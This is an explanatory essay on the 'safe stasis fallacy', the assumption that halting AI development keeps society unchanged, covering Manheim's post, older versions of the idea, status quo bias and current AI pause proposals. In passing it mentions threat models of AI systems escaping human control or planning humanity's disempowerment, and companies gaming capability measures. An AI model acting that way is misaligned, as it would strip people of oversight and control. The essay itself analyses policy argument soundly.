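# The safe stasis fallacy: does halting a technology keep society as it is?

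## What the argument says and where it comes from

The safe stasis fallacy is the assumption that if technology stays as it is, society will also stay as it is, and so remain as safe as it is. Suppose a hospital decided to use only the antibiotics it had in 1990. Bacteria would keep evolving resistance to those drugs, and infections that doctors could once cure would start killing people again. Patients would become less safe even though the technology stayed the same, because their safety also depends on things outside the technology that keep changing.

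The name comes from *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a four-paragraph post that the risk researcher David Manheim published on 5 February 2024 on the Progress Forum, a discussion site for people who study technological and economic progress. He discussed technology in general but wrote most about artificial intelligence, and the policy he had in mind was stopping its development.

Technological stasis is a state in which a technology, or technology in general, has stopped advancing, whether or not anyone chose it. A pause is a deliberate halt to a specific AI activity, such as training more capable models, for a set time or until some condition is met. Medicine and robotics can still advance during a pause on training, and a country can enter stasis without any law against invention. "Society" is a looser term, but its institutions matter most in this debate. These are the lasting sets of rules, roles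 and expectations through which people act together, such as courts, parliaments, professions and schools.

People who ask for a pause mostly fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of what makes the future worth having. They expect developers to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and they doubt that anyone will know how to control it by then. The AI safety researcher David Krueger, in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, calls the end of humanity "more likely than not" on the current path. For someone with that estimate, most earlier technologies are a poor guide, because engineers made aircraft and boilers safer by studying the ones that failed, and nobody would be left to study a failure that killed everyone. A pause would give researchers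 time to do the safety work first.

The fallacy can also enter an arithmetical case for waiting. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Working in a utilitarian framework, which adds up well-being over all time, Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth accepting if it cut existential risk by one percentage point, because a surviving civilisation might last for billions of years, and one percent of one billion years is ten million. But the calculation works only if that one point is a net figure, after subtracting any danger the waiting itself brings. Leaving out the subtraction treats stasis as safe. If the risk of catastrophe were just one in a million per year, humanity's chance of surviving a ten-million-year wait would be about 1 in 22,000. Over a ten-year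 pause, the same yearly risk would add up to about 1 in 100,000, which is negligible beside the kind of danger Krueger fears.

### Manheim's claims

Manheim calls this assumption "a critical failure mode in many discussions of technological risk". He attributes it to some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. He doesn't name any of them or quote an argument that contains the mistake, so it is unclear how common the mistake is, and a pause advocate can fairly ask for an example.

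His first illustration is the movement against nuclear power. Its members did not campaign for coal, but the pressure for economic growth continued, so on his account delaying nuclear technology led to more coal and no fall in power use. He concludes that the campaigners damaged the environment to the extent that they succeeded. The mechanism is substitution, in which people still want what the blocked technology would have supplied and get it from somewhere else. Manheim cites no energy statistics to show that coal did fill the gap.

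For AI, Manheim claims that existing models would go on having effects after a halt, rather than that something dirtier would replace the models nobody builds. Propagandists would still have generative AI, which produces text and images, to help with mass disinformation. Employers would still automate large parts of modern work by putting today's systems to new uses, which economists call diffusion. Even if the world rolled back the last five years of AI progress, Manheim thinks it "vanishingly unlikely" that the pressure on middle-class jobs, artists and writers would ease. Society would also, he argues, have given up the productivity gains that could have paid for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

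The claim about diffusion is close to common sense, since a ban on training new models doesn't affect the copies already running. The claim about the rollback is much weaker. Image generators good enough to compete with illustrators arrived within those five years, and it is hard to see why removing them wouldn't help illustrators. Neither harm on his list, disinformation or the loss of jobs, is an existential catastrophe, so someone who wants a pause to prevent extinction could accept both claims and still want the pause.

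Manheim seems to see this, because he ends by declining to say which side is right. He calls the choice "a risk-risk tradeoff", meaning that every option, including doing nothing, carries risks that have to be compared. He lists three strategies that someone who accepts all of his points might still support, and recommends none of them. The first is to accelerate through the "time of perils", a period in which humanity can destroy itself and has not yet learned to make itself safe. The second is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The third is "to shut it all down". He writes that the perils of stasis "aren't necessarily greater" than those of progress. In the Progress Forum version, but not the Effective Altruism Forum copy, he adds "in a given instance", which makes the comparison depend on the case.

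Manheim does not claim in the post that stasis is the more dangerous option, and anyone who cites it as proof that a pause would do more harm than good has misread it. Some people do hold that stronger view. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes participants in the debate who seem to think that a long-term halt to AI progress would probably end in death or dystopia, and disputes their view. Manheim's claim is compatible with either position.

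Readers objected in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy. One, who had worked in regulation in both the nuclear and AI industries, thought the two a poor comparison because fear of nuclear power had produced heavy and effective regulation, which was perhaps what made the industry so safe. Manheim replied that he was pointing to the same error in both fields, not comparing their safety. The reader also doubted that a real pause was possible, and likened technical progress to a tide that comes in whatever anyone decides. Manheim answered that public pressure against nuclear power seemed to have stopped the tide. That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can ever hold a technology back, but the same reader had already observed that regulators can control nuclear power through licensing, resources and capital, and may not be able to control AI in the same ways.

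Another commenter worried that companies selling harmful products would use the argument. Fossil fuel companies defend themselves by pointing to biofuels and sustainable aviation fuel, and nobody can disprove the promise that a later version of a harmful product will repair the damage done by the present one. The commenter wanted to keep the term for cases in which a new technology might be less harmful than the thing it replaces. Nuclear power would qualify because it was meant to replace a harmful energy source, but AI art would not, because the artists it replaces are not harmful. The worry is reasonable, but the restricted term would still cover the coal example while excluding most of what Manheim says about AI, which concerns systems that are already here and still spreading.

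### Anslow's remark

Manheim credits the idea to a "Lewis Anslow", whom he quotes as calling the "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration" a fallacy. This is almost certainly Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist who curates Pessimists Archive, a project on the history of technophobia. No source for the exact words has been found, and no title in the Pessimists Archive newsletter matches them. They may come from a thread that Anslow kept on Twitter for nearly two years under the heading "Blackmirror Fallacy", after the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*.

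He explained that phrase in *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?*, a Faster, Please! newsletter from about early 2023. People commit the fallacy, he said, when they overestimate the risk of technological acceleration and underestimate the risk of stagnation. His examples were nuclear power in Europe, organic farming in Sri Lanka and vaccine hesitancy during the pandemic. In The Guardian's *Black Mirror's pessimism porn won't lead us to a better future* (2025), he called much the same mistake the "Frankenstein fallacy", in which people flee the speculative risks of the future and end up with the proven dangers of the past. The United States and Germany turned from nuclear energy towards coal and oil, he wrote, and India, Brazil, Mexico and Thailand outlawed vapes while leaving tobacco cigarettes legal.

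Anslow's claim is bolder than the one Manheim built on it. Manheim rejects the premise that society stays the same if technology does. Anslow says that people overestimate new risks and underestimate old ones, and to show that he would need an independent measure of how large the risks really were. He offers a list of cases in which, by his account, caution backfired. It would also be easy to list cases in which caution helped, such as the American drug regulator keeping thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s while it was causing birth defects in Europe. The contrast between speculative and proven dangers is also of little help with extinction, which remains speculative until it happens. The two men also differ about AI. Anslow told the newsletter that fear of AI has the quality of a religious moral panic, while Manheim calls the risk from present systems "very arguably significant".

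### Older forms of the idea

The idea that preserving something requires some change is much older than either of them. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke wrote that a state "without the means of some change" also lacks the means of its own conservation, and might lose the part of its constitution it most wished to keep. His examples were the Restoration of 1660 and the Revolution of 1688, when England was without a king. He argued that both times the English repaired the part that had failed and kept the rest.

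Burke was allowing only limited change. He wanted it confined to the faulty part ("the peccant part only"), and elsewhere in the book he attributed the "spirit of innovation" to selfishness and limited views. The social theorist Peter King, in *Only Conserve*, warns that anyone who cites Burke in support of progress has seriously misunderstood him. Burke was also writing about constitutions, so his point applies to technology only by analogy. If anything, the analogy allows for a pause, since a legislature that halts a dangerous technology is using its means of change.

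Chesterton (1908), in *Orthodoxy*, came closer to describing the fallacy as Manheim states it. He wrote that conservatism rests on the mistaken idea that leaving things alone leaves them as they are, when in fact it leaves them to "a torrent of change". His example was a white post, which soon turns black if left alone, so anyone who wants it white must keep repainting it. The example supports half of the argument, that keeping something as it is takes work. But the work Chesterton describes is maintenance with the same white paint each time, and a town that banned every new kind of paint could still keep its post white. The passage would support an argument against stopping a technology only if the upkeep of society could be shown to depend on new inventions, or on that technology in particular.

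The closest precursor in the AI debate is *Why safety is not safe*, which a user called rwallace posted in June 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. It opens with a short story set in 3009, in which a librarian travels by horse and cart to find out what ended an "Age of Legends" when people were said to have flown to the moon. He finds no traces of war or disaster and dies forty years later without an answer. Eventually the sun grows hotter and humanity goes extinct, still confined to Earth. rwallace then argues that human minds evolved to notice leopards and enemies, and so react to violent dangers but miss slow decline. The main historical example is China, whose ocean-going fleets reached East Africa in the fifteenth century and had vanished by the sixteenth. Other civilisations carried on when China faltered, but rwallace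 fears that in a globalised world there may soon be no others, and concludes that humanity should advance "as quickly as possible" and settle space while it still can.

This goes well beyond Manheim, who never says that faster is safer. One of the first commenters on the story pointed out that the disagreement was largely empirical. If the first highly capable AI will determine the future all at once, getting it exactly right matters most, but if the danger from AI is negligible and the future is one of gradual space settlement, speed matters most. The Chinese example also fits the moral less well than it first appears to. By rwallace's own account, the immediate cause of the fleets' disappearance was political, and historians still disagree about the underlying causes. The trouble in government came before the loss of the technology, so the example is no evidence that a society that deliberately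 halts a technology will see its government decay.

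## Checking whether an argument makes the mistake

Manheim and rwallace start from much the same observation, that a society can get worse while its technology stands still. rwallace concludes that humanity should advance as fast as it can, while Manheim makes no recommendation. Numbering the premises makes it easier to see what rwallace added.

1. The state of society depends on many things besides the technology under discussion, including the uses people find for the tools they already have.
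2. Some of those things will keep changing after the technology stops.
3. Some of the changes will make serious harm more likely.
4. Over the same period, stasis will do more expected harm than continued progress.

The first two premises are enough for the weak conclusion that society will change even if technology does not. Adding the third gives the middle conclusion, that stasis carries risks. The strong conclusion, that stasis is riskier than progress, also needs the fourth premise, which does little more than restate that conclusion as a comparison of amounts. Anyone who asserts the fourth premise needs to estimate both amounts.

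Few people would dispute the weak conclusion, but it doesn't establish the middle one by itself, because some changes are improvements. During a halt to the training of new models, hospitals might get better at using the old ones, and fewer patients would die. The middle conclusion doesn't establish the strong one either, because stasis could carry risks and still be safer than progress. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 2 percent in a decade of stasis and 15 percent in a decade of progress. Stasis would be much safer, though it would be much more dangerous if the figures were reversed. The first three premises could be true in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which case is real.

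A pause would carry risk even if society did not change, because a constant yearly risk, such as that of nuclear war, adds up to a larger total risk the longer the pause lasts. Someone who expects a pause to keep the world as safe each year as it is now could be right about that and still be wrong to treat the pause as free of risk.

### Finding the baseline

Calling a course of action dangerous implies a comparison with an alternative. To check for the fallacy, a reader can ask whether the argument compares AI development with today's world or with the world as it would be after years of a halt. If it uses today's world, the reader can substitute the later world and see whether the conclusion still holds. It often will, because a pause advocate who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can accept that society would decline considerably during a pause and still prefer one.

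Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the best-known advocates of restraint. Fortune (2026) quotes him accusing governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The comparison implies that stopping is safe, because a player who puts the gun down walks away unharmed. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison and instead describes a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation for severe heart disease, which the patient will still have if they refuse. He points out that 170,000 people already die every day, and he denies that the alternative to AI is "a risk-free baseline".

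The roulette image fails the test, but Russell's complaint can hold without it. He calls the governments' conduct a "dereliction of duty" because they let private companies take a risk on everyone's behalf. That could be wrong even if halting is also dangerous, just as a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent is at fault however bad the disease is.

The same check applies to Bostrom's own numbers. In this paper he counts only the interests of people already alive, whereas his earlier calculation in favour of very long delays counted all future generations. In his simplest model the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, provided the launch doesn't kill everyone. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so for any *x* below about 97 percent.

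The 40 years come from today's life expectancy, so this simple model assumes that medicine will stay at its present level for decades. Bostrom relaxes this assumption later in the paper, which can change the result a lot. If there were a 10 percent chance that ordinary medical research would bring the same 1,400 years to people now alive, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 176 years, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 87 percent. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, which makes the acceptable risk 33 percent. If ordinary medicine could add the same 20 years, no risk at all would be worth taking on this measure. Assuming that medicine won't improve can therefore make a halt look worse than it would be, as well as better.

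In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the years of a halt more fully. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a global ban on advanced AI. They expect biomedical research to continue during a halt, with help from narrowly focused AI, and they suggest preserving the brains of people who die before it ends in the hope of reviving them later. Their baseline includes change, but every change they list is an improvement. They leave out whatever might get worse, such as relations between nuclear powers or the quality of government. The omission hardly matters to their argument, because they believe that racing ahead would kill everyone, and almost any decline is better than that. A reader who puts the risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent can't adopt their conclusion without also considering what might get worse during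 a halt.

The length of the halt matters too. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". The baseline is a permanent halt, which wolajacy defends by arguing that AI progress now depends on a surge of investment that a pause would end and that would be hard to start again. But wolajacy grants that Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing power, would continue, which suggests a slow restart more than a permanent halt.

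Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about a technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. Her reasoning seems right about a permanent halt, but it is less reassuring about one that lasts 30 or 50 years, which is long enough for a good deal to go wrong.

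Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 review of a debate about pausing AI, shows the effect of a longer horizon most clearly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. If AI never arrives, he sees a better than even chance that within 100 years humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He thinks synthetic biology is the most likely cause of extinction, and after that he fears stagnation, rising totalitarianism, falling birth rates and decaying institutions. These are one writer's guesses, and the second figure combines extinction with impoverishment, which a civilisation might recover from. But he compares AI with the world after a long halt, as the test requires.

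### Whether anyone holds the assumption

A critic could say that nobody makes this mistake. When the investor Marc Andreessen attacked the supporters of "technological stagnation", Fortune (2023) accused him of inventing opponents and asked who these people were. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* is open to the same challenge, because it names nobody who commits the fallacy. One commenter, who had worked in regulation, agreed with Manheim that the fallacy appears in much AI safety reasoning, but gave no example either.

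Several people who want AI companies to stop don't assume that a halt would keep society as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares say it could be a "great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, so they don't regard permanent stasis as a good outcome. In *Stop!*, the technology investor Geoff Ralston (2026) begs developers not to build systems that improve themselves, but also urges society to spread the benefits of the models it already has. He expects and wants a great deal of change after the halt. Manheim, who named the fallacy, has himself argued for a kind of pause, so he evidently doesn't think that a case for pausing depends on it. According to Astral Codex Ten, he proposed a monitoring agency like the American drug regulator, with a pause that might last only until the agency was running.

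The assumption is easier to find in analogies and rhetorical questions. Bostrom says that Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, as well as Russell, use the roulette comparison. He also describes people who ask whether it wouldn't be "wildly irresponsible" to expose the whole species to a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation. The answer seems obvious only if the alternative carries a much smaller chance. A wait of one year almost certainly does, but someone with Alexander's view of the future could reasonably hesitate to say the same of a wait of a century.

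The objection is right that none of these writers explicitly defends the assumption, but they still make it when they leave the risks of waiting out of their comparisons. People can do this without believing that those risks are zero, and a critic will usually get further by asking them to include the risks than by accusing them of believing that a halt would keep society as it is.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

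Status quo bias may explain such omissions. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define it as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred what they had, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable service. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single study like this may have another explanation, and they rely on the larger body of research.

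Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. When people think that raising it would be bad, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they have to explain why the present value is better than those on either side. Very few values of any quantity have that property, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one did. Bostrom and Ord applied this to human intelligence, arguing that people who oppose a safe way of raising it, but would be horrified by a plan to lower it, need some reason to believe that humanity already has the best amount.

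For AI, the obvious quantity to test is its rate of progress. Pause advocates pass because they think a faster pace would be worse and a slower one better. People who oppose both a slowdown and a speed-up have to explain why they favor the present pace. That pace depends on competition between companies, the supply of chips and the mood of investors, and it would be odd if these happened to produce the best one. Someone in this position could still reply that changing the pace would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord allow for such answers, and give the example of the United States keeping its old units of measurement because switching to the metric system would be so expensive.

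A pause is harder to defend under the test if the quantity is the capability of AI systems, because someone who wants to hold capability at today's level has to say why it shouldn't also go down. After the 2023 debate, Manheim reported that a "non-trivial group" did want to return to the time before GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, for safety reasons. Others can say that the world has lived with today's models without catastrophe, so removing them would sacrifice real benefits for little extra safety, while much stronger models might permanently escape human control. That answer is sensible, and it doesn't require today's level to be exactly right. Bostrom and Ord would insist that the unknown effects of a change include good ones, and that uncertainty favours keeping things as they are only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. But they admit in a footnote that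 their test is weaker for big changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one, and the jump from today's models to superintelligence would be a very big change.

"Status quo" is also ambiguous. Bostrom and Ord note that it can mean either the present value of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. A pause on AI would preserve the status quo in the first sense, by keeping capability at its present level, but disrupt it in the second, because companies would otherwise keep building stronger models. People attached to the status quo could therefore favour a pause or be reluctant to interfere with the companies.

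Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, uses both meanings. Suppose a new training method is about to double the speed of AI progress, and governments impose limits that hold it at the old speed. Some years later the method stops producing gains, and if the limits stay, progress will fall to half the old speed. The question is whether governments should then lift the limits. Someone who would keep them prefers a slower pace than today's and so has a reason to support limits now, without waiting for a breakthrough, while someone who would lift them is at least consistent. The test only reveals what a person already believes about the pace of AI, and whether that belief is right depends on the risk estimates that premise 4 requires.

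### The converse mistake

It is just as much a mistake to conclude that going faster is safe because standing still is dangerous. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "societies, like sharks, grow or die" and that a lack of growth leads to internal fighting, collapse and eventually death, so he doesn't assume that stasis is safe. But he also claims that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, without accounting for the deaths AI itself might cause, a possibility Fortune raised in reply. He also moves from a warning about halting technology in general to a claim about slowing AI, though a pause on training AI models would halt far less.

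Matthew Yglesias, in his newsletter Slow Boring, described a related error he called "the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy". Technological progress has done humanity enormous good overall, and the error is to conclude from this that every instance of it is good. Yglesias had abandoned several drafts about the fallacy because he feared that nobody believed anything so obviously false, and he published only when the manifesto came out. His counterexample is that recent improvements in making and distributing fentanyl, a powerful opioid, have raised productivity and killed many people. A reader replied that techno-optimists don't think all progress is good and simply distrust activists and officials to decide which kinds to allow. That position is more defensible, but it concerns who should judge a technology and has no bearing on whether the technology is safe.

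A more careful writer can make the same jump. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, James Pethokoukis describes an economic model in which faster growth can lower the long-run risk of extinction, and ends by telling policymakers that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". The "may" is needed because the model concerns technological development in general, and its authors claim only that concern for survival should "typically" favour speed. AI could be an exception. Pethokoukis also mentions a different model, by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, in which people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about AI unless it can lengthen their lives.

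Alexander's figures seem to favor accelerationism, but he writes that he doesn't have to support it just because 20 percent is smaller than 50 percent. The 50 percent is for a century without AI, and nobody in the debate he was reviewing thought a pause could easily last that long. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 7 percent per decade. The danger from social decline would be smaller in the first decade than later, because Alexander expects the decline to take generations to reach a crisis. He thinks short, well-designed pauses could greatly improve the chance of AI going well while allowing little social decay.

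### Companies that sell the cure

The commenter who raised biofuels in reply to *Safe Stasis Fallacy* worried that a company whose product does harm can also use the claim that stopping is dangerous. The commenter distinguished an oil company that develops sustainable fuel on the side from one that devotes all its resources to it, and suggested that the same distinction might apply to AI safety research and AI development in general.

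This objection doesn't refute the premises. An oil company's motives are no evidence about what would happen if oil production stopped, and an abrupt stop would cause some real harm. But the objection does show that the middle conclusion can justify little. If standing still carries risks, that is a reason to want a remedy, but it supports the company's existing business only if the remedy depends on that business. Sustainable fuel mostly doesn't depend on selling more oil, although oil profits might help pay for the research. People can also check a company's promise before the remedy arrives by looking at how much it spends on the new fuel and whether its total emissions are falling.

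For AI, the corresponding question is whether the promised benefits require the dangerous systems. Ralston thinks many don't. He would fund specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and not pursue general superintelligence. Others reply that superintelligence could cure diseases far sooner than specialised tools, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it could. That is a real reason to build the general system, but a developer who gives it still has to weigh the time saved against the chance of disaster.

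Manheim's own post is open to the objection at one point. He would fund a basic income from AI's productivity gains, but part of the reason for wanting one is that AI threatens people's jobs. The gains would reach those people only if a government taxed the gains and handed out the money, and faster progress in AI doesn't guarantee that any government will.

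## What an AI pause would stop and what it would leave running

Manheim's predictions depend on which activities would stop and for how long, but he wrote only about stopping AI progress in general. Every office could keep the chatbot it already uses if governments banned only the training of stronger models, but some offices would lose theirs if governments banned possession of the strongest existing models.

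The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become.

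| Proposal | What it would halt | For how long | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the agreed period |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set term | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
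| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: the ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | A new law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: the pause | Advanced AI development | No set term | A working federal regulator with rules and a process for reviewing models |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November 2026 | Progress past each agreed level of capability | No set term | A demonstration that safeguards are good enough for the next level |

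### What each proposal is for

No AI company halted its work in response to the 2023 letter. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, had not expected it to stop the companies. Nobody has observed a pause on frontier training, so the evidence about what would happen during one is indirect.

The halt would have been narrow even if every company had complied. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. The signatories also expected society to keep changing. They looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems and society would have time to adapt, and they wanted well-funded institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption they expected from AI.

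Manheim's complaint does fit one part of the letter. Before calling for the pause, the signatories asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether people should automate away all the jobs. GPT-4 could already write propaganda, and the pause would have left it on sale. The Future of Life Institute proposed other remedies, such as watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm, but those would have been needed with or without a pause. The organisers conceded in the FAQs that the new rules would take longer than six months to set up, so the pause could have ended before they were ready.

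The Statement on Superintelligence has a smaller target. Its introduction lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, and attributes them all to superintelligence. It suggests that other "innovative AI tools" may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The organisers went further in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, where they hoped for a "pro-human AI renaissance", which would itself change society. Because the prohibition has no end date, it could last for decades, giving existing AI far longer to spread than a six-month pause would.

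The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to a summary from Senator Sanders's office, the Act defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level. It sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence.

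The bill's text may reach further still. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Schlangen concludes that the Act would outlaw models the leading companies have already built. If he is right, Manheim's claim that "stopping future progress won't reduce the impact of extant innovations" would be false of the strongest current models under this law. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder outcome, in which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and a company might be able to keep selling a model after altering it.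 Weaker models would presumably stay in use under either reading.

The sponsors' main reason for the Act is the risk of losing control of AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office, Sanders calls for a ban on "systems that humanity cannot fully control". He and Casar don't claim that the ban would protect jobs or keep society as it is.

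Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but propose limits on how far AI may get ahead of people. Such a limit works like a pause that begins only when a company reaches it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman promise to preserve human control over the future, but they expect nearly everything else to change. In *People must remain in control of the future*, his commentary on the post, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether that criticism is fair depends on whether the companies would stop and wait at each limit or move it whenever they came near.

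### Progress beneath a limit

To set a limit, the companies need a way of measuring capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and before each token the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the model's loss is

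*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a company that accepted a limit would agree not to let the figure fall below a certain value until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

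Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss. It depends only on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems and is rewarded for doing them well. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit based on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

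A company that had reached the pause's limit could keep the same underlying model for years and still make it much better at programming, research or hacking. The model's capability would keep rising, though perhaps more slowly, while the official measure stayed the same.

A limit on computing power would have a similar gap. The organisers of the 2023 letter suggested in their FAQs that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, which most researchers then considered a good proxy for a model's power. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing. To stop capability from rising, a pause would have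 to limit reinforcement learning and efficiency research as well as the size of training runs.

### What would go on spreading

Suppose a pause does stop capability from rising, but companies can keep selling their existing models. A 2023 article in City Journal argued that researchers and programmers were "nowhere close to unlocking the full potential" of even the previous generation of models. People in the field use the term "capability overhang" for this gap between what a model can do and what anyone has used it for so far. The article concluded that a pause would not prevent considerable social disruption, which was "already baked in".

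The number of users has kept growing. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT alone had 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Alphabet announced in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. But the models were improving quickly in those years, and some people surely signed up because a new model could do something the old one couldn't. The figures therefore don't show how fast use would grow if the models stopped improving.

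Counting users also overstates how much they use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The figures are more than two years old, and use has grown since. But light use leaves room for growth during a pause, because someone who uses a chatbot for one hour a week could use the same chatbot for ten.

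Falling prices would encourage this. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop and much faster than the average.

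A pause would probably slow this trend. Part of the fall in costs comes from cheaper chips and better software for running existing models, and most pauses would let that work continue. But a large part probably comes from training new, smaller models that match the large ones of a year or two before. The 2023 letter would have allowed companies to train small models, and OpenAI's limits would too, but the Act's pause on advanced AI development might not. Developers also often use their largest models to help train small ones, so halting work on the largest would eventually slow progress on the small ones. If a pause removed half of the yearly improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, costs would fall about 3.6-fold a year instead of 13-fold. Over three years they would still fall about 47-fold, which would make many uses affordable that are too expensive today.

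A halt to large training runs would also leave companies with spare chips, which they could use to serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how a company divides its computing power, which a regulator could use to check whether chips were being shifted to customer use. A bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Because both training and everyday use need data centres, the bill would also slow the spread of existing models, which a pause on training would not do.

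New products would keep appearing as well. A developer can connect an old model to a company's records, let it run other programs, or have several copies check one another's work, all without training anything. Two 2026 studies of programmers give some idea of how much such changes can achieve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

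Most of the extra code in that second study evidently got held up before it reached customers, perhaps in review and testing, or because customers had no use for more software. During a pause, firms could work on some of these obstacles by reorganising how they review and release code, which would increase the benefit of today's models. Lack of demand would be harder to fix, and so would any obstacle that only a more reliable model could remove.

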